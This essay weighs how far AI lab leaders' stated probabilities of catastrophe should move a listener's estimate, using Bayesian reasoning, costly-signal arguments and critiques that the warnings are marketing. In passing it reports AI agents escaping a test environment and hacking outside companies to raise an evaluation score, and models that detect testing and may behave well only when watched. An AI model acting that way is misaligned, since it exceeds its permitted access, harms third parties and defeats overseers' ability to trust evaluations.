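# How much weight to give AI lab leaders' stated probabilities of catastrophe

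## What AI lab leaders have said about catastrophe, and what the numbers mean

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems think the technology could end in catastrophe, and some of them give a probability. This number is usually called p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Lab leaders, the executives and senior researchers at the companies building these systems, tend to give figures between 10% and 25%. Because they have seen models that the public has not and hear what their colleagues say in private, their numbers are evidence, though of uncertain quality, and anyone who hears one has to decide how far to change their own estimate.

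These figures reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, with a post on X that drew more than 100 million views. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

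Two of his former colleagues then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. He wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

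Of the three, only Hubinger gave a number. Coxon and Marks described what other people believe, and neither said how many people or how strongly. The claim that worry is widespread has some support. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The number of signatures cannot show whether worry rises with rank. Such a rise would matter because senior staff presumably see more, but for now the claim rests on one well-placed person's impression.

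Hubinger's post came while Anthropic was preparing the prospectus for its stock market listing, and much of the public took it for either a blunder or fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offered a third explanation, that people inside and outside the labs understand such numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

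### The statements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given figures since at least July 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk "that this will go wrong". At a Washington summit in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates, and he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In June 2026 he reaffirmed a range of 10–25% in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The site that published the transcript summarised the outcome as "civilizational collapse". He gave all three figures aloud, in answer to an interviewer. Amodei (2026) wrote about the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but said there that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even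 likelihood."

Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, has given the same range, 10% to 20%, for different outcomes. In March 2024, he put the chance that AI "will end humanity" at "about 10 percent or 20 percent or something like that" (Kashmir Reader, *Elon Musk says there could be around 20 pc chances of AI destroying humanity*). At an investment conference in Riyadh that October, he gave 10% to 20% as the chance "that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In a 2026 interview with The Economist, he gave the same range for the annihilation of humanity, according to Fong in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*.

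Musk said in 2024 that he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the two men's estimates side by side, as most such lists do. The estimates are not fully independent, because Musk was at least partly repeating Hinton's.

Other lab leaders give warnings without a figure. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In the same interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said he did not want "to go too doomer" and that things had gone quite well so far. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told a Dublin summit in October 2026 that the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents were "early warning shots".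 He said bigger ones could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up, though today's systems are not yet powerful enough to do major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said only that the odds of extinction are not zero, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

| Speaker | Builds AI? | Date | Outcome and figure | Horizon | Source |
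|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly": 25% | None stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | June 2026 | "Civilizational collapse" (a summary's wording): 10–25% | None reported | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| Elon Musk | Yes | 2026 | Annihilation of humanity: 10–20% | None reported | Fong |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Cited September 2026 | Human extinction: 10–20% | None reported | Axios |
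| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Yes | September 2026 | AI kills all humans: more than 10% | Ten years | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | September 2026 | "Unknown waters": no figure | None | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | October 2026 | Larger AI hacking incidents: no figure | One to two years | The News International |

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

Much of the apparent agreement among the lab leaders' figures comes from rounding and loose wording. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, plots dozens of such numbers on one scale but cautions against comparing them directly, because they differ in their definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions.

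The figures are for different outcomes. Extinction is one way for humanity to lose control of its future, and losing control is one way for things to go badly, so a consistent person must give the wider event at least as high a probability as the narrower one. Amodei's 25% is for a very wide event. His two figures in 2025 added up to 100%, which left no room for a middling future, so either "really, really badly" included everything short of a triumph or he was speaking loosely. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for the narrowest event, the death of everyone. It is also only a lower bound, so a person who believes 11% and a person who believes 60% could both agree with it. Hubinger is quite possibly the more pessimistic of the two, despite the smaller number.

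Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% shows how easily people can mistake which outcome a probability refers to. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, a research group. In July 2026 he appeared on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, in an episode whose title gave a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong". *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that many people wrongly took this as his probability of human extinction. The figure was for a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and Kokotajlo corrected himself during the interview to say that extinction was only one possibility within it. Extinction can be much less likely than takeover. If one such takeover in three killed everybody (an invented share, for illustration), a 70% chance of takeover would mean a 23% chance of extinction.

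Time horizons cause as much trouble. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", roughly four years away, and Marks of "the next few years". Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Amodei's figures, and those of Musk and Hinton as reported, have no end date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later turned his claim into a chance of more than 10% "by 2030", which is far more alarming. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% over the first four, while a 10% chance over four years would mean about 23% over ten. The same yearly risk that gives 10% in a decade gives 65% in a century. A constant risk is a simplification, since the people who worry most expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, but the arithmetic shows why a probability without a time horizon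 is hard to use.

Some statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That is a strong claim, but it leaves open how likely people are to build superintelligence that way. The same week, he said unconditionally that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Anyone compiling a single p(doom) for him would have to choose between the two statements and then supply a number, since neither includes one.

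To get from a conditional probability to an overall one, a forecaster multiplies. Write S for "superintelligence arrives within the horizon" and D for "existential catastrophe". If catastrophe can come only through superintelligence, then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S).

Two researchers can give similar probabilities of catastrophe for very different reasons. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving this decade and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which gives an overall probability of 15%. Another puts those chances at 90% and 15%, which gives 13.5%. The first thinks superintelligence is very dangerous but probably some way off, while the second thinks it is nearly here but mostly manageable. New evidence that it was close would raise the first researcher's figure sharply and the second's hardly at all.

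A less visible condition is how people respond. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, told a summit in October 2026 that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three, then said, "It depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*. It is unclear whether his figure already allows for governments and companies changing course. Amodei's figure has the same ambiguity, since he argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's own actions lower the probability. A speaker who thinks warnings do some good should give a higher probability of catastrophe if nothing changes than of catastrophe overall.

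Answers may depend on a question's wording even when the question is written down and the outcome is fixed. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, Nolan reported. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first. Differences in who answered each question could account for part of the gap. Still, the typical answer doubled with a change of wording, so the difference between one lab leader's 10% and another's 20% may reflect little more than how the interviewer phrased the question.

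### Probability, odds and the tests of a forecaster

A probability can also be written as odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance that the event happens for every four that it doesn't. Odds make it easier to see how far apart two people's estimates are. Amodei's range of 10–25% runs from odds of 1 to 9 up to odds of 1 to 3, so the odds at the top are three times those at the bottom.

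Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of 50 events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who averages 70% on events that happen and 10% on those that don't has good discrimination. One who says 20% every time has none, even if exactly a fifth of the events happen and the calibration is perfect. An expert may have one skill without the other. For example, a safety researcher might be very good at telling which of two models is more dangerous and still be far off on how dangerous either of them is.

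We can't measure either skill from a single forecast. If humanity is intact in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's statement, because a person who gives extinction a 10% chance expects survival nine times in ten. A rival who had said 1% would have given survival a probability of 0.99, against Hubinger's 0.90 (taking his figure as exactly 10%), so survival would favour the rival by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophe did happen, nobody would be left to learn from it. Evidence about lab leaders' calibration has to come from their other predictions, or from how people in similar positions have judged other dangers.

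A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable cases. If 4 of 200 dams of one design have failed, the base rate of failure is 2%. A forecaster can start from that rate before considering the details of a particular dam. With AI, comparable cases are hard to choose. No technology has wiped out humanity, but if one had, nobody would be alive to count it. There has also never been a technology that could outthink its makers.

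The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should move someone from that starting point. It is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that lab leaders would voice serious alarm 60% of the time when a catastrophe really was coming and 20% of the time when it was not. Their alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 3. The rule for using it, Bayes' rule, is short when written in odds:

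odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Someone who began at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would move to odds of 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. This calculation doesn't use the percentage that the lab leader named. The change in odds depends on how much more likely lab leaders are to warn of catastrophe when the danger is real than when it isn't. If they would talk the same way in either case, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should not change, even if the number is large and the speaker is sincere.

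Disagreements over what to do with lab leaders' numbers are disagreements over that ratio. Suppose a listener starts at 2% and hears Amodei say 25%, and both mean the same outcome over the same horizon. The listener can accept the number and move to 25%, as a patient might with a specialist's prognosis, which multiplies the listener's odds by about sixteen. Going higher, to 30% or more, makes sense if Coxon is right that executives publicly understate their fears. The listener can also settle between 2% and 25%, because a speaker's commercial interests or circle of colleagues may have pushed the figure up. Or the listener can ignore the number and stay at 2%, on the view that it is a guess with no information in it, which is roughly how Hinton has described all such estimates, presumably including his own.

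## The case that insiders' numbers are sincere and, if anything, too low

Someone who accepts a lab leader's number in full, or goes above it, assumes that the leader is sincere and better informed than outsiders. Lab leaders and their staff are insiders, people whose position gives them access to non-public information about a danger. Axios' reporters had talked for months with dozens of them, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Axios argued that "it seems reckless not to take them seriously", since they see models before the public does. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) includes a blunter post by Coxon: "Do not underestimate the power of this technology." He expected superhuman systems that could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

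### What insiders can see

Besides unreleased models, lab staff see internal data and test results. Outsiders learn some of this later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, included previously unreported company data on how much AI was speeding up AI development. By then, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Any OpenAI employee who knew about this earlier had better evidence than the public about how such systems behave.

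Insiders also know how far to trust the tests. Coxon told Axios that models detect when someone is testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaved well only when tested, its results would make it look safer than it is.

This private evidence informs only part of an estimate of catastrophe. Take the route in which an AI system seizes control against its developers' wishes. Write C for "AI becomes capable of overpowering humanity within the horizon", M for "such a system has goals its developers did not intend" and F for "people fail to stop it". The probability of catastrophe by this route is

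P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M).

Lab staff have an advantage in judging C because they see the next models first. They also have useful evidence about M, but it comes from today's models, and the question is about far more capable ones. F depends heavily on governments, armed forces and rival companies, which AI researchers have no special insight into. Suppose an insider uses private evidence to estimate C at 80% and M at 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 10% if people would fail to stop such a system a quarter of the time, and 30% if they would fail three-quarters of the time. So the whole spread in lab leaders' figures could come from F, the term that inside access helps them least to judge.

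In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on what builders and societies do, and rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Insiders have a good view of one part of this, their own company's conduct. Coxon's testimony about Anthropic's conduct was fairly mild. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

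An obvious objection to the access argument is that the insiders have not shared what they saw. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's remark that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information". Confidentiality rules may explain some of the vagueness. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". But an insider with nothing alarming to reveal would sound just as vague. Coxon had also worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he was presumably better placed to judge capability than misalignment. And people with access can be badly wrong. Newport, in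 *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Whether access improves forecasts in practice has to be checked against the historical record.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it. Common-law courts generally refuse hearsay, but they admit some statements against interest, which are so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make them only if they believed them. A researcher who says their employer's product may kill everyone seems to be making such a statement.

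A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a large sacrifice from someone who did not believe it. A likelihood ratio measures its strength. Suppose 5% of researchers who feared a catastrophe would resign and give up their shares, but only 0.5% of those who did not fear one would (invented figures). A resignation would then multiply the odds that the researcher sincerely fears a catastrophe by ten.

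Coxon's resignation fits the definition reasonably well. By his account he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' equity vests after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably had vested stock. Even Forlini, who disliked the post's vagueness, gave him credit for "putting his money where his mouth is". However, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that critics say he had been there only six weeks. That would make the sacrifice smaller, since he would have had to work another four months or more to earn the shares. He would also have seen less of the company.

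Axios did not put a value on the grant, so it is unclear how much he gave up. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the Anthropic shares easier to lose and still gives him a stake in the industry. One of his posts floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. A ban would presumably reduce OpenAI's value, in which case the warning went against his financial interest in a second way. But if talk of danger makes AI companies look more valuable, as people who call it fear marketing believe, he could gain from it.

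The resignation is hard to explain unless Coxon meant what he wrote. But it is much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because a person could reasonably give up a lot of money over either a 3% or a 30% chance of helping to kill everyone.

Hubinger's post is better evidence for a number because he gave one. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence also came from the person responsible for the work, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed. Boasting about a dangerously powerful product might attract investors, but admitting that your own team has not worked out how to control it probably would not. Still, the post may not have hurt him much inside Anthropic. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo wrote that Amodei's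 agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which is roughly right about its value as a signal.

### What executives say in private

The argument for going above the stated numbers rests mainly on Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Some of his colleagues supported him in general terms. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, had written in July that "most industry leaders have an uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong, but he did not explain how he knew. Axios' conversations with dozens of insiders are the best evidence independent of Coxon and his colleagues' posts. However, Axios gave no private figures and warned that such vague statements were "impossible to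 validate or appraise".

Lab leaders have reasons to choose mild words. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urged people to "avoid doomerism" and wrote that sensational voices had made a backlash inevitable by using off-putting language in 2023 and 2024. Someone who thinks this way will speak calmly about a danger that frightens him. He may still give his real probability when asked, and Amodei had said 25% four months before the essay.

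This evidence makes it likely that lab leaders sound more worried in private than in public. It doesn't show that their private probabilities are higher, because a person can be terrified by a 5% chance of extinction and say so only to friends. An email in which an executive gave a higher probability than they gave publicly around the same time would be far better evidence than anything Coxon or his supporters have offered. Without it, a listener has a reason to adjust the public estimates slightly upwards but can't tell by how much.

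### The July 2026 letter

Coxon was far from alone, but those who left before him did not all make the same claim. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a judgment about priorities. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", but he did not say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

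The largest collective statement is the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list from the day of publication has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026), and more people signed later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the letter. The signatories warned of "a real risk" of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in case the world needs them. The letter gives no probability or date, does not mention extinction, and does not call for a slowdown now.

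The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, approved of the vagueness, because it allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. For the same reason, the letter is poor evidence for any particular number. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign it as comfortably as a person who puts it at 60%. The comments that some signatories left range about that widely:

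- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".
- Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes the most likely, but the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously.
- Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

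Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter far too soft. He took the concession in its first sentence that a better future "is not guaranteed" as a polite way of saying that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%.

The letter also doesn't show what most lab staff think. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, compared the signatures with headcounts from LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the rest may have agreed without signing, or never been asked. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which made signing less risky, yet 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some of them presumably thought that being named could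 harm them.

The September warnings also shouldn't be counted as coming from new people, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the letter. paddo reports that Thezvi called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal views they already held once others have gone first. Lichtenberg raises the possibility that it was instead an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because many others seem to hold it. Agreement among a hundred researchers is strong evidence if they reached their fears separately, but if most of them took the fear from a few colleagues, it is worth little more than those colleagues' opinions. The letter shows that Hubinger and Marks were worried before Coxon's post, so they were not merely following him, but it doesn't show where any of the three got the worry.

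### Why worried people keep building

The most common reason for doubting the warnings is that the people who make them keep developing AI. Skeptics argue that if Amodei really believed AI had up to a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, he would stop. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace of capability improvements. In November, Amodei offered a first step, under which Anthropic would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. He wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer left him nearly speechless.

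Lab staff reply that they are in a race. Marks wrote that developers continue because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there. Coxon described the same belief at Anthropic, and left because of it. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. Amodei is especially doubtful that China would honour a pause. "I don't trust China at all," he said in an interview that Good Morning America reported.

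This reply is logically sound. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic continues and 22% if it drops out and leaves the frontier to less careful companies. Continuing is then the safer choice, even though he thinks the danger is enormous. Someone whose two figures were 1% and 1.1% would also continue. The decision depends on how much one company changes the risk and on the expected benefits of AI, which Amodei thinks will be huge. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. So his decision to keep building is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own number.

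The race explains why a worried lab would refuse to stop alone, but such a lab should still be eager for a binding agreement that stopped everyone, and should take any precaution that would barely set it back against rivals. Amodei's record on this is mixed. He signed the July letter and has asked for legislation, but he wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman said that the July hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab can evidently pause alone for at least a short time. People may also believe in the race partly because it lets them carry on. Coxon, who had worked on both sides of the rivalry, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, and that it could help justify pushing ahead.

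## The case for marking the numbers down

Critics give three reasons to discount lab leaders' stated probabilities, two of which apply even if the leaders are sincere. Each calls for a different correction. If talk of danger is good for business, leaders may state higher probabilities than they believe, and the listener has to guess what they actually believe. If the labs attract people who were already worried, their estimates are honest but partly formed before they saw anything at work, so the useful information is how much those estimates have changed since they joined. If colleagues got their fears from the same reading and conversations, the listener can accept each person's number but should count fewer independent opinions.

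### Whether alarm is good for business

According to the marketing argument, warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract the enormous investment they need. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could wipe out civilisation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

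Neither writer accuses the people giving the warnings of lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. This weakens the case for a discount, because an estimate can attract investors and still be sincere. Commercial interest distorts the numbers only if it changes what people say or which people the public hears. It could change who gets heard without any dishonesty. A company that gained from alarm would let its worried researchers post freely, while a company that lost money by it would tell them to stop, so the public would hear mostly from researchers at companies that profit from alarm.

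Makers of dangerous products have more often understated their risks, so the case for marking the numbers down needs some evidence that AI is different. Two days after Coxon resigned, Peck (2026) reported analysts' views of the warnings in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said that some shareholders feared the talk would prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute theirs. These few opinions suggest that doom talk does AI companies little harm with investors, but they don't show that it helps, and nobody in the article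 measured how a warning affected a company's value.

Some of the recent alarms don't look like publicity. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch discussion in which Kirsten Korosec suggested that constant reports of models breaking their limits amount to showing off, perhaps unintentionally. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought that incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looked more like companies losing control of their own systems.

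According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the most popular cynical theory is that if governments come to see AI as too dangerous for most companies to handle, they may reserve it for a few large, well-connected ones and ban the rest. Anthropic does try to shape the rules it will face. A leaked draft of its proposed AI bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it not clearly better than passing nothing. Mowshowitz takes the danger of AI seriously, so his criticism carries some weight.

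The draft bill is good evidence that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but much weaker evidence that the company exaggerates the danger to get them. A 10–25% chance of civilisational collapse is a strange claim to make for that purpose. Fear of cyberattacks or engineered viruses would justify licences for large companies just as well, and a government that took extinction seriously might halt the work or seize the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights possible nationalisation as one of the risks Anthropic disclosed to its investors.

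### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential buyers of its shares. If the company believed that fear of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus was the obvious place to appeal to that fear.

US securities law punishes false statements of material fact in a prospectus and the omission of material facts that investors needed. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important.) Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed and the banks that underwrote the sale, who avoid liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Buyers can't win such a case by arguing that the company warned them too much. Lawyers therefore include every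 danger they can think of, so the presence of a warning is weak evidence that anyone at the company believes it. Before the filing, The State of AI contrasted this liability with the previous five years, when existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and had helped to set its products apart.

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, against 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), but many of those words concern ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computing power. On extinction, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", among others, that advanced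 AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

That sentence would be true even if the concerns were baseless. After Hubinger's post and Amodei's interviews, leaving it out would have been an obvious omission. As far as press reports show, the filing contains no probability, although Amodei had reaffirmed his 10–25% four months earlier. A number would have helped anyone who later sued, who could argue that the company had set it too low or left out the facts behind it. Lawyers would probably have struck the number out even if every director believed it.

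Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its filing because it wants to claim a great mission and still sound "as much as possible like a normal company". He found existential risk mentioned only briefly and "in the passive voice", and alignment problems mostly treated as prosaic. At the start of the document, the company writes about cures for major diseases and faster economic growth. The founders' letter does say that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is a very mild form of the pitch that the critics describe, linking power to danger.

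If the simplest version of the marketing theory were right, Anthropic would have made far more of the danger in its prospectus. The law would have allowed the founders to dwell on extinction in their letter. A subtler version could still be right, in which months of public warnings had already done the advertising and the prospectus could be sober. A company with sincerely worried staff and cautious lawyers would also have produced much the same text. The filing is therefore only moderate evidence against the marketing theory. It is also a reason to doubt that correcting for salesmanship should always mean lowering the stated probability, because Anthropic chose the calmer wording when it had shares to sell.

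### Who was worried before they had access

Alexander's main evidence that lab leaders are sincere is that they gave "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". This is a good answer to the charge that their warnings are marketing. But it is also the main evidence for selection, which is a reason to rely less on their numbers, since people who were worried before they had access cannot have got that worry from what they saw inside the labs.

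Worry about AI is part of the reason the labs exist. Seymour notes that fear of AI helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders told investors they started it "in large part" to secure AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The staff of such companies would be unusually worried even if they had never seen an unreleased model. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other 100 put it at 20%, for an average of 3.8%. If a lab hires 50 people from each group, the average among its staff is 11%, nearly three times as high.

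The early statements fit this picture. In 2011 and probably 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts on AI and related subjects. Most of them seem to have found human extinction from human-level AI implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was an exception. He told Kruel that the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk, while an early backer of OpenAI, said that climate change would not kill everyone but AI "could render humanity extinct", a remark Seymour takes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Fifteen years after Kruel's interviews began, the figures that lab leaders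 give all fall within Legg's range.

Amodei's history is more mixed. Alexander dates his concern to October 2013, when Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a long debate with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2014) described him as a member of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom regard AI as a leading threat. But he took the less worried side in the disagreements that MIRI recorded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, gave the example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei found that kind of failure implausible. He also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that only answers questions. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation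 about MIRI strategy*, he doubts that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because it used methods whose inner workings nobody could understand.

By July 2017 Amodei worked mainly on safety at OpenAI and feared an arms race between AI developers. This fear brought him little commercial benefit. When an adviser he had hired proposed a coalition of labs to avert such a race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money, by the adviser's account. So Amodei seems to have grown more worried after he entered the industry, and selection can't fully explain his number. However, he gained access and worried colleagues during the same years, and his early statements don't show how much each influenced him.

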